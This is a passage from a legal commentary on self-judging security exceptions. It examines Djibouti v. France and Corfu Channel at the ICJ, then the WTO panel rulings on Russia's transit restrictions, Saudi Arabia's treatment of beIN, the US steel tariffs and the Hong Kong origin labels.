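The Court rejected these arguments. It could not conclude that Djibouti had known, and it held that information picked up from the press did not count. A state also could not meet the duty to give reasons by disclosing them in litigation "some long months later" (paragraph 151). Even if the missing letter had arrived, a bare reference to Article 2(c) would not have been enough. France owed "some brief further explanation", which would have helped show its good faith and might have let Djibouti revise its request to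 avoid the problem (paragraph 152). The judges unanimously found that France had breached Article 17.

The International Court of Justice could reach that finding without deciding anything about French security, because it only had to compare a one-sentence letter with a requirement to give reasons. Under a self-judging clause, procedural duties like this may be what a court can most easily enforce. Without access to secret files, it can check whether the state gave reasons, whether the right official made the decision, and whether the stated grounds are of a kind the treaty allows.

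Keith thought that having to write down reasons also disciplines the official who makes the decision and lets the other state judge whether the refusal was lawful. Because Djibouti never wrote back to ask why France had refused, Keith would have denied it any practical remedy.

But breaching the duty had little consequence for France. Djibouti argued that a refusal without reasons was invalid, but the Court held that Articles 2 and 17 contained separate obligations. If the parties had wanted to make one depend on the other, they would have written that into the convention (paragraph 156). France could therefore rely on Article 2(c) and keep the file. Djibouti's only remedy was the Court's declaration that France had breached Article 17. The reasons were already public, so the Court did not order France to publish them.

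Drafters can avoid this result by providing that a state may rely on the clause only if it gives specific reasons by a deadline, so that a silent refusal has no legal effect. They should also name the official or body that must decide. The Court took both the duty to give reasons and the rule about competent authorities from the text of the 1986 convention, and the general principle of good faith might not supply either in a treaty that omits them.

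### Evidence that only one side holds

Good-faith review is hardest when the government holds all the evidence about its own motives. The Court faced a similar problem in its first contentious case, *Corfu Channel*, decided in 1949. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and it had no access to Albanian records or officials.

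The Court would not assume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they were in its waters. But it recognized that a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents the victim from getting direct proof. It therefore allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Such evidence carried special weight when a series of connected facts led logically to one conclusion. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts who visited the coast found that lookouts would have noticed the minelaying. The Court concluded that Albania must have known and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

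The same approach could help a state prove bad faith under a self-judging clause, although a government's beliefs are generally harder to prove than what its lookouts could see. The state might show that the government had tolerated the supposed threat for years, or that its own ministers had thought a narrower measure was safe. Djibouti had evidence of the second kind in the French defense minister's letter. But that letter was also consistent with an honest disagreement between a minister and an independent judge, so it could hardly have met the standard in *Corfu Channel*.

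*Corfu Channel* also shows how little a court may infer when a government refuses to produce a document. Albania claimed that the British ships had been on a hostile mission, and the Court asked Britain for their orders. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. Under Article 49 of its Statute, the Court can call for documents but can only take formal note of a refusal. The judges accepted that they could not know what the orders contained, but they declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the ships' actions showed. They found that the passage had been innocent.

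A state's refusal to produce documents may add weight to other evidence, but it did not replace that evidence in *Corfu Channel*. Security clauses make the problem worse, because the withheld documents may be what the government says it needs to protect, as in the Borrel case. A state that expects to challenge another's use of such a clause has good reason to have the treaty guarantee access to the evidence.

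## Russia's transit restrictions and the 2019 WTO ruling

In *Djibouti v. France*, France accepted that the International Court of Justice could review its use of a self-judging clause. Russia took the opposite position when Ukraine brought a WTO case over restrictions on freight crossing Russian territory to Central Asia. It argued that no panel could review a government's use of the GATT's security exception. The panel rejected this argument but still ruled for Russia. Under its report, *Russia* (2019), the panel decides some questions under Article XXI(b) and the state decides the others, subject to a light check on its honesty.

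### The restrictions and Ukraine's complaint

Ukraine had belonged since 2011 to a free trade area with Russia and other former Soviet states, and had taken part in early talks on a closer bloc, the Eurasian Economic Union. The government that took office in February 2014 chose economic integration with the European Union instead. It signed the political part of an association agreement in March and the trade part in June. Relations with Russia broke down during the same months, and several countries imposed sanctions on Russian companies and individuals.

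Russia responded on 7 August 2014 by banning listed foods and farm products from the United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia and Norway. In November it stopped transit shipments of the banned goods from entering through Belarus, to keep traders from using that route to evade the ban. Goods bound for Kazakhstan or beyond had to enter through designated checkpoints elsewhere.

On 1 January 2016, the day the European Union and Ukraine began applying the trade part of their agreement, Russia suspended free trade with Ukraine and extended the food ban to Ukrainian goods. It also required all road and rail freight from Ukraine to Kazakhstan to enter Russia from Belarus, rather than directly from Ukraine, and to carry identification seals and registration cards. On 1 July it applied the same rule to freight for Kyrgyzstan, and barred Ukrainian goods from transit to either country if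 they were on the food list or subject to Eurasian union import duty. The Kazakh or Kyrgyz government could ask for an exemption, but Ukraine said that Russia had never granted one.

Ukraine requested consultations, the first step in a WTO case, on 14 September 2016. The talks failed, and in March 2017 the WTO set up a panel chaired by Georges Abi-Saab, a former member of the Appellate Body. Seventeen other WTO members joined as third parties, and ten of them presented arguments. Ukraine relied mainly on Article V of the GATT, which guarantees freedom of transit by the most convenient routes and forbids distinctions based on goods' origin or destination. Apart from some procedural objections, Russia relied only on Article XXI(b)(iii), the clause on wars and emergencies, and did not try to show that its restrictions complied with Article V.

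### Two arguments against any ruling

Russia said its restrictions were a response to an emergency that had arisen in 2014. It claimed sole discretion to decide what its essential interests were and what they required. It argued that the WTO, as a trade body, was not equipped to judge such matters, including whether an emergency existed, and that a ruling would interfere in the affairs of a sovereign state. Russia therefore argued that the panel should record only that it had invoked the exception.

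The United States, a third party, wanted the same outcome. In a November 2017 letter, it said the panel lacked authority to review Russia's invocation of the security exception. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction, in the sense that the WTO's members had created the panel and referred Ukraine's complaint to it. But it maintained that the dispute was non-justiciable, because there were no legal criteria for judging what a state considers necessary for its security.

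No other third party went that far. The European Union thought a panel could fully review whether an emergency existed. Canada and Singapore would have left that question largely to the state, but they still wanted a panel to check that it acted in good faith. Their position shows that a panel can have jurisdiction over a clause while leaving nearly everything in it to the state.

The WTO panel first considered whether it had jurisdiction. An international tribunal can decide this for itself, and the WTO's dispute rules contain no special procedure for cases under Article XXI. The panel also had a standard mandate, unlike the GATT panel on the Nicaraguan embargo. Only the wording of Article XXI itself could therefore remove jurisdiction, so the panel had to interpret the words "which it considers" before it could decide whether to hear the case.

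The panel rejected the American argument on the same basis, because it also depended on reading the clause as wholly self-judging. In a footnote, the panel also rejected the idea that the dispute was too political for a ruling. It noted that the International Court of Justice hears cases that depend on a legal question, whatever their political background, and that the Appellate Body had disapproved of panels declining to exercise jurisdiction they validly held.

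### How far "which it considers" reaches

The panel accepted that the grammar of the chapeau allowed three readings (paragraph 7.63). The words "which it considers" might cover only whether a measure is necessary, or also which security interests are essential. On the widest reading, they would also cover the listed circumstances, so the state would decide for itself whether there was an emergency. The panel tested the widest reading first because Russia's objection to jurisdiction depended on it.

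The panel rejected that reading mainly because, as Ukraine had pointed out, the three listed items would limit nothing if the state could decide for itself whether they applied (paragraph 7.65). The panel added that an outsider can establish the matters the items describe. Comparing dates shows whether a measure was "taken in time of" an emergency, and whether a war exists is a question of fact. The limits of an "emergency in international relations" are less clear, but the panel concluded that the phrase must refer to the same kind of objective fact because it appears in the same list.

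The panel interpreted "emergency" from the surrounding words. The phrase "war or other emergency" makes war one example of an emergency, and the exception's other two items concern nuclear materials and military supplies. All of these raise defense or military interests, or an interest in maintaining law and public order, so an emergency must too. The panel defined it as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state" (paragraph 7.76). A political or economic dispute, however serious, qualifies only if it raises defense, military, or law and public order interests.

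This definition is broader than its derivation suggests. On the day the report came out, a comment on a trade law blog, *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, called "heightened tension or crisis" a low standard and suggested that any of the military operations the United States was then conducting around the world would meet it. The link to defense or public order narrows the definition a little, but tension between armed states nearly always has a military side. The panel thus kept the power to decide whether an emergency exists but set a standard that many governments could easily meet.

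The panel also reasoned that a wholly self-judging exception would conflict with the GATT's purpose of making trade commitments secure and predictable. Such an exception would be a potestative condition, under which a member's obligations depended on a "mere expression of the unilateral will of that Member" (paragraph 7.79). Lauterpacht had made the same objection to the French reservation in 1957. The objection applies more strongly to Russia's reading of Article XXI than to most security clauses, because that reading would let a state release itself from any GATT obligation, at any time, by its own declaration. But governments can agree to a self-judging clause, as the United States and Peru did in 2006. The argument is therefore about what the GATT's members probably intended, and it would not apply to a treaty that clearly made its exception self-judging.

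Russia had asked the panel to look at how governments had treated Article XXI since 1947. The panel surveyed their statements and found no common understanding of the article. It observed that most invocations of the emergency clause had involved armed conflict or acute crisis, but gave this no legal significance.

The survey also includes a case in which a government declined to defend a doubtful security claim. In 1951 American legislation restricted dairy imports as necessary for essential security interests "in the existing emergency in international relations". Canada and Denmark thought national security seemed to have little to do with controlling cheese imports, and the American administration agreed. Its Under Secretary of Agriculture had warned the Senate that other countries would use the same excuse against American farm products. Fearing such imitation, the United States conceded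 that the restrictions were inconsistent with the GATT before anyone had ruled on the security exception. In return, the other GATT members let the Netherlands limit imports of American flour, renewing the permission each year until 1959.

### The drafting record of 1947

Under the Vienna Convention, an interpreter may use a treaty's drafting history to confirm a reading of its text. The GATT's security exception came from the draft charter of the International Trade Organization, which was never established. In February 1947 the draft still had one article for all its exceptions, from public morals to arms traffic, and the security items had no self-judging language. The United States then proposed moving the security items to the end of the charter, where they would apply to every chapter, and offered new wording on 4 July.

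The American delegation had argued over that wording in private. The panel relied on Kenneth Vandevelde's study of the delegation's minutes in the American archives. The War Department's representative wanted a paragraph that would let each country interpret the exception for itself and exempt it from the charter's dispute procedure. The delegation rejected this proposal (paragraph 7.89 and its notes).

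The delegation still disagreed about whether a country should decide for itself that its action related to the listed subjects. One draft protected action that a country "may consider to be necessary and to relate to" those subjects, which would have let the country decide both points. The alternative kept the older phrase "relating to", so the country would judge only necessity. Supporters of the first draft wanted to preserve American freedom of action. Opponents feared that other countries would abuse the same freedom, and one said it would be better to give up the charter than to include such an escape. The delegation voted for the alternative. Some members had reasoned that the United States would have no practical need for an unlimited right.

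These minutes are weak evidence of what all the GATT's members intended, because they record one delegation's private debate. They are stronger evidence against the United States, whose delegates had voted down much the same reading that it put to the panel seventy years later.

The negotiators' public discussion of 24 July 1947 is better evidence. The Dutch delegate asked what "essential security interests" and "emergency in international relations" meant, and worried about "a very big loophole". For example, because several peace treaties were still unsigned, the Netherlands might claim that an emergency continued and protect its farmers in the name of food supply. The American delegate agreed that an exception for any measure relating to a country's security would "permit anything under the sun". The Americans were thinking of emergencies like the years before they entered the Second World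 War, when they tightly controlled trade because of the fighting in Europe. The American delegate also said that nobody could deny a country the right to determine its own security interests in wartime. These answers support the panel's view that the drafters gave countries some latitude over their interests and the measures needed, and used the list to prevent abuse.

The exchange with Australia is harder to interpret. The Australian delegate asked whether moving the clause to the end of the charter would exempt it from the procedure for consultations and disputes. The American said it would not, because no article was exempt from that procedure, and Australia dropped its concern. But he also said that nobody could claim that an action under the security article violated the charter, although a country harmed by such an action could still seek "redress of some kind". That resembles what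 trade lawyers call a non-violation claim, which concerns lost trade benefits and does not allege a breach of the rules. He also assumed that the action really fell under the security article and did not say who decides that. The panel could fairly cite the exchange to show that security measures remained open to dispute settlement, but a government that wants to avoid findings of breach can also cite it.

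Another change in the drafts is evidence against judicial review. Earlier versions let countries refer some questions about the security exceptions to the International Court, but a subcommittee deleted that provision in late July 1947. The panel mentioned the deletion in a footnote without discussing what it meant. The drafters may have become wary of judges ruling on security, or may have thought the general procedure was enough. The drafting record is more mixed than the panel's summary suggests. It supports a reading that already had good grounds in the text, but would not establish that reading on its own.

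The panel concluded that it had jurisdiction to decide whether Russia met the requirements of the clause, and that invoking the exception was not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny" (paragraph 7.100).

### Proof of an emergency that Russia would not describe

A WTO panel normally looks for a breach before considering exceptions. This panel first asked whether there had been an emergency. It reasoned that a war or similar crisis changes the whole setting for judging a trade measure, and that it would not need to weigh the restrictions against milder alternatives.

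Russia had said very little about the emergency beyond giving the year, 2014, and insisting that Ukraine knew the circumstances. Ukraine answered that it and the panel were "left in the dark" and that Russia had not met its burden of proof. At the second hearing, in May 2018, Russia asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about whether there would be an emergency if a neighboring country had unrest close to the border, had lost control of that border, was sending refugees across it, and had, along with other countries, imposed sanctions without United Nations approval.

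The panel asked how closely Russia's hypothetical matched actual events. Russia replied that it had used a hypothetical to avoid introducing information it could not disclose. It then referred the panel to a report that Ukraine had written in 2016 for a routine WTO review of its trade policy. In that report, Ukraine named the annexation of Crimea and the military conflict in the east as causes of its economic troubles. Ukraine objected that, under WTO rules, these reviews are not intended to serve as a basis for dispute settlement. The panel allowed the reference because Russia was using it only to identify the events it meant.

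The WTO panel considered this enough to identify the situation. To decide whether the situation was an emergency, the panel used public evidence, including two UN General Assembly resolutions that Ukraine had submitted as exhibits. The first, from March 2014, showed that relations between the two countries had become a matter of international concern. The second, from December 2016, condemned Russia's "temporary occupation" of Crimea and referred to the Geneva Conventions, which apply in armed conflict. The panel also cited the sanctions against Russia as evidence of the situation's seriousness. It found that an emergency had existed since 2014 and that Russia had introduced all the restrictions during that emergency (paragraphs 7.122 to 7.126).

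Russia therefore proved its emergency largely with its opponent's documents, including two resolutions that Russia had voted against. The panel was lenient about the burden of proof, but this was defensible here because nobody seriously doubted that there was a conflict. A government that relied on a threat known only to its own intelligence services could not expect to find the same support in public records.

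The panel also held that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency (paragraph 7.121). Ruling on responsibility would have required three trade adjudicators to judge the conflict itself. But this means a state can help cause an emergency and then rely on it to escape its obligations. Drafters who want to prevent this need to write an exception into the clause, because a panel that only asks whether the condition exists will not consider who caused it.

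### Interests, plausibility and necessity

The panel still had to apply the chapeau. It described essential security interests as those relating to a state's basic functions, namely protecting its territory and population from external threats and keeping law and order at home. Because the particular interests depend on a state's situation and perceptions, the panel left each member, in general, to define its own.

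Good faith limits that freedom. A member may not use Article XXI to get around its obligations, for example by relabeling as "security" the trade interests it had agreed to pursue within the trading system (paragraph 7.133). It must also describe its security interests "sufficiently enough to demonstrate their veracity" (paragraph 7.134). In an armed conflict those interests are fairly obvious, so a brief statement may be enough. The further a situation is from war or a breakdown of public order, the more specific the member must be.

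Russia had mentioned only features of the emergency that concerned the security of its border with Ukraine, without explicitly naming any interest. Because the situation was so close to war, the panel found this "minimally satisfactory" and saw no sign that Russia was invoking the exception simply to escape its obligations (paragraph 7.137).

The panel then applied good faith to the link between the restrictions and those interests. It required that measures be "not implausible" as protection for the interests the state has put forward (paragraph 7.138). Russia's restrictions would have failed this plausibility test only if they were so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly believe Russia had adopted them to protect its security.

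Ukraine argued, with good evidence, that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The restrictions began on the day the agreement took effect. A Russian state office had said that Russia was suspending free trade because the agreement had taken effect without a settlement that met Russian interests, and the press had reported the prime minister's position that Ukraine could not belong to both free trade areas. Russia feared that European goods would enter its market disguised as Ukrainian ones. The title of the decree that diverted the freight referred to "economic security".

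The panel accepted that the 2016 restrictions were a direct response to the trade agreement, but said this was only part of the explanation. It found that Ukraine's decision to turn towards the European Union could not reasonably be separated from the events that followed and led to the emergency. The 2014 restrictions were easier to connect to the emergency, because they enforced Russia's food ban, a response to sanctions that other countries had imposed over the emergency. All the restrictions also limited freight from Ukraine, and the emergency affected Ukraine's border with Russia. Some trade still crossed parts of that border, but the panel did not think this undermined its conclusion (paragraph 7.145).

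Once the restrictions had passed this test, Russia alone decided whether they were necessary. Ukraine had asked the panel to check whether Russia could reasonably have thought them necessary, and the European Union wanted it to look at available alternatives. Both cited an arbitration over bananas between Ecuador and the European Communities, in which the arbitrators had reviewed a decision made under the words "if that party considers". The panel distinguished that case because the rule there also required the state to apply certain principles when deciding, and Article XXI has no such requirement.

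| Element | Who decides | Test | Finding on Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the panel may hear the case | Panel | Its mandate and the meaning of Article XXI | It may |
| War or other emergency | Panel | Objective finding of fact | An emergency since 2014 |
| Measure "taken in time of" the emergency | Panel | Comparison of dates | All restrictions qualified |
| Essential security interests | State | Good faith, with a duty to describe the interests | Minimally satisfactory |
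| Link between measure and interests | State, subject to the panel's check | Not implausible | Not implausible |
| Necessity | State | No further review | Left to Russia |

Russia therefore won on every restriction before the panel because of the security exception. The panel added that in normal times Ukraine would have made a prima facie case, one strong enough to succeed unless rebutted, that the restrictions breached the freedom of transit. It examined this so that the Appellate Body could finish the case if it reversed the ruling on security. Neither side appealed. The WTO adopted the report on 26 April 2019, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, which also describes a finding of no breach as unusual for a WTO panel.

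### Weaknesses of the plausibility test

The panel's reasoning about Russia's interests is nearly circular. Its plausibility test compares a measure with the interests the state puts forward. Russia had put forward almost none, so the panel inferred them from the emergency. It then asked whether the restrictions were too remote from the emergency, and treated their connection with the emergency as evidence that they protected Russia's interests. The panel never required Russia to explain how sending a train through Belarus made Russia's border safer.

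The panel had some reason for restraint. When two countries are in conflict near their common border, it is hard to dismiss limits on traffic across it as a pretext. If the panel had asked how well the detour worked, it would soon have had to judge necessity, which the text leaves to the state. But it could have required Russia to name the interest at stake without judging necessity. The panel accepted Russia's defence even though Russia had given it less explanation than France gave the International Court by showing it the judge's note.

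The test also deals poorly with mixed motives. The panel's example of bad faith was a government that presents an ordinary trade interest as a security interest, which assumes the two can be told apart. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen's *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 remark that "trade policy is national security policy". Russia's worry about disguised European goods was commercial, but it arose from a political break that ended in armed conflict. The panel required only a plausible security purpose and did not ask whether it was the main one.

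A stricter good-faith review, such as Michael Hahn's check for whether a measure protects domestic industry, might have made the outcome less certain. As Russia pointed out, restrictions on transit do not shield Russian producers from imports, but they could still have helped Russian companies that competed with Ukrainian ones for customers in Kazakhstan. The panel did not pursue that possibility.

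The test is more demanding when the emergency and the measure are less closely related. According to the blog comment, the United States could probably show an emergency, but would find it very difficult to connect its military operations abroad with the tariffs it had recently imposed on national security grounds under Section 232 of its Trade Expansion Act. In *Separating the Political from the Economic*, Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen likewise see the ruling as allowing later panels to review possible abuses. Russia's case did little to show how strict the test is, because a conflict on the border made almost any restriction on cross-border freight look plausible. Panels from 2020 onwards had to apply the test to situations further from war.

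### Withholding information under Article XXI(a)

Russia defended its silence under paragraph (a) of Article XXI, the self-judging right to withhold security information. Unlike paragraph (b), paragraph (a) doesn't list the circumstances in which it applies, so a state may rely on it in peacetime and for any kind of information. The panel's main argument for reviewing claims under paragraph (b) was that a list of limits must limit something, and that argument doesn't apply to paragraph (a).

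Russia argued that paragraph (a) of Article XXI meant nobody could require it to explain its restrictions further. Ukraine replied that the paragraph did not relieve Russia of the burden of proving its defense under paragraph (b). Brazil, a third party, also thought that a state still had to give reasons. The WTO panel noted the dispute but did not need to rule on it in its analysis of Article XXI, because the public evidence and Russia's hints were enough for that analysis.

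Ukraine's position fits the text better. A right to withhold information protects a state from having to disclose it, but does not oblige a panel to assume that the information would have proved the state's case. Otherwise a government could establish any emergency by declaring the evidence secret, and paragraph (a) would restore the unreviewable exception that the panel had rejected under paragraph (b). On this reading, a state may keep its secrets but risks failing to persuade the panel with the evidence it does disclose.

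The panel's approach can be hard on a government facing a genuine but hidden threat. It asks for the most detail when a situation is furthest from open conflict, which is also when the evidence is most likely to be secret. A state facing a covert sabotage campaign, for example, would have to say more than a state at war, even though it could safely reveal less. A panel could help by accepting a general description of the threat and of how the measure responds to it, without names or sources.

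The United States once offered something of this sort. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American controls on exports to Eastern Europe and asked for full information about the licenses. The United States cited paragraph (a) and refused to reveal which goods it regarded as most strategic, but it gave dollar figures for the licenses it had approved for various products to show that it was applying the controls selectively. The other GATT members could examine these figures while the sensitive list stayed secret. Czechoslovakia asked the members to find a violation and lost by seventeen votes to one, though a vote among governments early in the Cold War is poor evidence of what a panel would accept as proof.

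A state could also submit evidence under seal, and the panel in Ukraine's case had already adopted special procedures to protect confidential business information. But a company usually wants to keep its figures from competitors and the public, whereas a government in a security dispute may most want to keep its evidence from the opposing state. The opposing state cannot answer evidence that only the judges see. The GATT has no procedure for deciding when such secrecy would be fair, and paragraph (a) lets a state withhold the evidence even from the judges.

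## WTO security rulings from 2020 to 2022

Russia won its case without explaining how its restrictions protected its border, so it was unclear whether a government could ever fail the plausibility test. By the end of 2022, WTO panels had considered the security exception in three more matters, though none of those rulings became binding. Saudi Arabia passed the test on one measure and failed it on another. The United States lost over its metal tariffs and over labels on goods from Hong Kong, both times because the panel found no emergency.

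### Saudi Arabia and the beoutQ broadcasts

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar, closed its borders and ports, and ordered Qataris to leave. It accused Qatar of supporting terrorism and interfering in other countries' affairs, which Qatar denied. Several other governments also broke with Qatar. The next day Saudi news outlets announced "anti-sympathy" measures against support for Qatar.

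Two months later a pirate service called beoutQ began operating. It retransmitted copyrighted broadcasts, including those of the Qatari company beIN, and sold set-top boxes and subscriptions in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere. BeIN could not sue in Saudi courts because no Saudi law firm would act for it. The Saudi authorities did not prosecute beoutQ, despite prima facie evidence that people or companies under Saudi jurisdiction ran it.

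Qatar complained under TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. Article 73(b)(iii) of TRIPS repeats the GATT's security exception for wars and emergencies. The panel in *Saudi Arabia* (2020) found that Saudi Arabia had breached TRIPS in two ways, by keeping beIN from getting lawyers and by not applying criminal penalties to beoutQ. It then considered whether the security exception excused either breach.

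Saudi Arabia refused to deal with Qatar even in the proceedings. It asked the panel to make no findings, on the ground that a trade panel could not resolve a matter of national security. But unlike Russia, it said it had "no problem with the good faith test" and left the panel to assess the evidence. The panel turned the 2019 reasoning into four questions (paragraph 7.242):

1. Was there a war or other emergency in international relations?
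2. Did the state act during it?
3. Did the state describe its essential security interests well enough for the panel to look for a link with its actions?
4. Were the actions so remote from the emergency that the state could not plausibly have considered them necessary to protect those interests?

The panel used this test because the TRIPS clause has the same wording as the GATT's and both parties accepted the 2019 interpretation. *Saudi Arabia-IP Rights and the security exception*, a post on a trade law blog, points out that the panel never said whether it agreed with that interpretation itself. The post's author liked the interpretation but wanted the panel to state its view clearly, because later panels are less likely to depart from a reading that several panels have followed.

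On the first question, the panel relied on the fact that states usually break off relations only as a last resort in a severe crisis, and that the United Nations Charter lists doing so among the measures the Security Council may order against a threat to peace. The panel also treated the accusations of terrorism as evidence of a crisis, without deciding whether they were true.

Qatar and Japan objected that Saudi Arabia's argument was circular. If breaking off relations creates the emergency that justifies breaking them off, the condition restricts nothing. The panel did not have to answer this objection, because Qatar was challenging the treatment of beIN and beoutQ, not the break itself (paragraph 7.264). A panel would find the objection harder to avoid in a case about the boycott as a whole.

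On the third question, Saudi Arabia had said it was protecting itself from terrorism and extremism, and the panel saw no basis for demanding more detail. The panel called the requirement to state a security interest "not a particularly onerous one", because its main purpose was to provide something to compare the measures with. It added in a footnote that a WTO panel was not well placed to judge which security interests are essential.

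### Why only one Saudi measure passed

The panel identified a general Saudi policy of ending all contact between Saudis and Qataris. A government that had expelled Qataris and barred them from entering might plausibly also keep them out of its courts and stop its law firms from representing them. The panel therefore accepted the measures that had left beIN without lawyers (paragraph 7.288).

Qatar's own argument had helped Saudi Arabia here. To show that the Saudi state was behind the law firms' refusals, Qatar had described the instruction to lawyers as "a natural application" of the anti-sympathy measures. This supported Qatar's claim, but it also connected the refusals to the emergency.

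The policy of avoiding contact with Qataris could not explain why Saudi Arabia had not prosecuted beoutQ. Prosecution would not have required anyone in Saudi Arabia to deal with beIN or any other Qatari, because the authorities could have used evidence from right holders in other countries. UEFA, the European football association, and BBC Studios had written to them about the piracy, and seven football organizations had commissioned a technical report on how beoutQ worked. Brazil and the European Union also noted that the piracy harmed their own companies. The panel found no connection in time or logic between the boycott and the failure to prosecute, and held that this measure failed the plausibility test (paragraph 7.293).

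Qatar had also argued that Saudi Arabia's real aim was to build up its own media industry, but the panel reached its result without ruling on that motive. The plausibility test is therefore more useful than it looked in Russia's case. A complaining state can win by showing that a measure does not fit its stated purpose, even if it cannot prove the government's real aim.

The test worked partly because the panel examined each measure separately. The United Arab Emirates, which had also cut ties with Qatar, argued that the panel should judge the boycott as a whole rather than test its parts out of context, and Saudi Arabia adopted this argument. If the panel had accepted it, almost anything that hurt Qatari interests could have passed the test as part of the boycott.

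The ruling is a weaker guide to cases in which a government explains its measures better. Saudi Arabia denied that some of the measures existed, so it could hardly explain why its security required them. It might otherwise have argued that tolerating beoutQ put economic pressure on Qatar. A panel might still have rejected that argument because of the harm to other countries, but it would have had to assess a stated reason instead of searching for one itself.

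### American tariffs on steel and aluminum

In 2018 the Trump administration imposed extra duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act. It also charged 50 percent on Turkish steel and exempted some suppliers, including Australia and South Korea. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought complaints, and the WTO issued a panel report on each on 9 December 2022.

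The administration's security argument was mainly about the American economy. According to Third World Network's account of the panel reports, the Secretary of Commerce had found that imports were weakening the domestic steel industry, which produced well below demand and used too little of its capacity to be viable. He said that if more mills declined, the country would have less capacity for a national emergency. He also blamed excess steelmaking capacity worldwide, led by China, and expected it to weaken the economy further.

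The United States did not accept that it had to prove any of this to the WTO. The Office of the US Trade Representative said the United States had held for over 70 years that WTO dispute settlement could not review issues of national security (USTR 2022). A respondent that takes this view has little reason to argue the facts in detail, since doing so might suggest that a panel may decide them. The United States still submitted documents about excess capacity, and the panel examined them.

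Two of the documents came from international meetings in 2018. In one, the chair of a ministerial meeting of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, described severe excess capacity in steel and aluminum as a serious concern. In the other, the G7 leaders called for prompt action on the recommendations of an international forum on steel. The panel observed that both statements covered many other economic subjects, and that the OECD chair had reported an agreement to "enhance cooperation" on the problem. The documents show that several governments took excess capacity seriously, but they are weak evidence of an emergency in relations between states because they describe governments working on the problem together.

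In the WTO (2022) report on China's complaint, the panel concluded that the United States had not established an emergency, particularly in the effect on international relations, and therefore rejected the security defense. It found that the duties exceeded the limits the United States had agreed to, and that the exemptions discriminated between WTO members.

The Secretary of Commerce had considered the strength of the domestic economy and production in some future emergency. The panel applied Article XXI(b)(iii), which requires an emergency in international relations that exists when the state acts. A government may have sound reasons to keep its steel mills open in case of war, but this clause is a poor fit for long-term preparation. The item on goods for supplying a military establishment might fit better, though only for some of the steel. No WTO panel had interpreted that item because,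 as *The National Security Exception at the WTO* notes, governments had relied only on the emergency clause.

China had also claimed that the duties were safeguards, which are temporary protections against import surges and have their own conditions under WTO law. The panel disagreed because the United States had adopted the duties under the security exception. The panel therefore relied on the American description of the duties to determine which rules applied, but it still decided whether the duties met them.

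### Labels on goods from Hong Kong

After China regained sovereignty over Hong Kong in 1997, the United States continued to treat the territory separately in trade, and Hong Kong's goods still carried the label "Hong Kong". China imposed a National Security Law on the territory in June 2020, after months of mass protests. On 14 July, President Trump determined that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough for separate treatment. He called the situation an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the United States and declared a national emergency. American customs then required Hong Kong's goods to carry the label "China".

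Hong Kong is a WTO member in its own right and filed its own complaint. Chaisse and Olaoye (2023) report in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement* that Hong Kong's government considered the financial effects minimal and sued mainly to protect its status as a separate customs territory. The panel agreed that the US marking rule treated Hong Kong's products less favorably than similar goods from other countries, which breached Article IX:1 of the GATT.

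The United States again argued that the security exception was entirely self-judging, relying heavily on grammar. It read each of the three items listed in Article XXI(b), including "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations", as a continuation of the clause that begins "which it considers". Under this reading, the state would judge both whether its action was necessary and whether there was an emergency. Hong Kong said that the clause ended before the list, so a panel could check whether the action fit one of the listed items.

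In the WTO's *United States* (2022), the panel explained why it preferred Hong Kong's reading. The United States accepted that "taken" must describe "action", because governments take actions, not interests, so its theory of one continuous clause failed for the item it was relying on (paragraph 7.50). The panel also noted that "considers" already goes with "necessary", and that the drafters would have needed extra words, such as "and to be", to make it cover "taken" as well (paragraph 7.66).

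The French and Spanish texts of the GATT, which have the same authority as the English, made the American reading harder to defend. The French text has a colon between the opening words and the list, and its word for "taken", *appliquées*, agrees with *mesures* (measures). In the Spanish text, *relativas* ("relating") introduces the whole list. It is feminine plural, so it agrees with *medidas* (measures), not the masculine *intereses* (interests). All three items must therefore describe the measures.

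The United States suggested that the Spanish wording might be a translation error, because the later WTO agreements on services and intellectual property use slightly different Spanish. The panel refused to replace one authentic text with another. It noted that negotiators had several chances to correct the text, and that the Spanish in the later agreements also connected the list to the measures.

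This comparison adds to the 2019 panel's argument that a list of limits must limit something, but the new argument depends closely on the wording. A treaty that protected action that a state "considers necessary and considers to be taken in time of an emergency" would leave both decisions to the state.

### How grave an emergency must be

The panel then concluded that an emergency must be "of the utmost gravity", amounting to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states or other participants in international relations (paragraph 7.306). It combined the meaning of the English word, which suggests a serious situation that requires urgent action, with that of the French and Spanish texts, which refer to "grave international tension". It also took war as an example of the kind of situation the clause covers.

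The panel compared the range of relations between states to a thermometer, with friendly relations at one end and a complete breakdown at the other. An emergency lies near the breakdown end, and most political disputes, even serious ones, are not close enough to it to qualify. Like the 2019 panel, this one expected more explanation the further a situation was from war (paragraph 7.312).

Unlike the 2019 panel's definition, this one does not require a link to defense or public order, so it could cover a wider range of disputes. But it appears to require a more serious situation than the "heightened tension" the 2019 panel accepted. The later panel said the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and the boycott of Qatar would both meet its standard.

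Chaisse and Olaoye regard the threshold as high and doubt that the United States could have met it even with stronger evidence about Hong Kong. They say the comparison with Ukraine could suggest that a government must prove a rupture of similar gravity. The panel said that an emergency need not amount to war, although it required a "near-comparable" effect on relations (paragraph 7.297). Chaisse and Olaoye also say that the panel did not consider the negotiating history, which they think has little relevance today, but the panel discussed that history when it considered whether the clause was self-judging. It also quoted the American delegate's 1947 remark about the years before the United States entered the Second World War as evidence that a war elsewhere can create an emergency for other countries.

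### Continuing relations with Hong Kong and China

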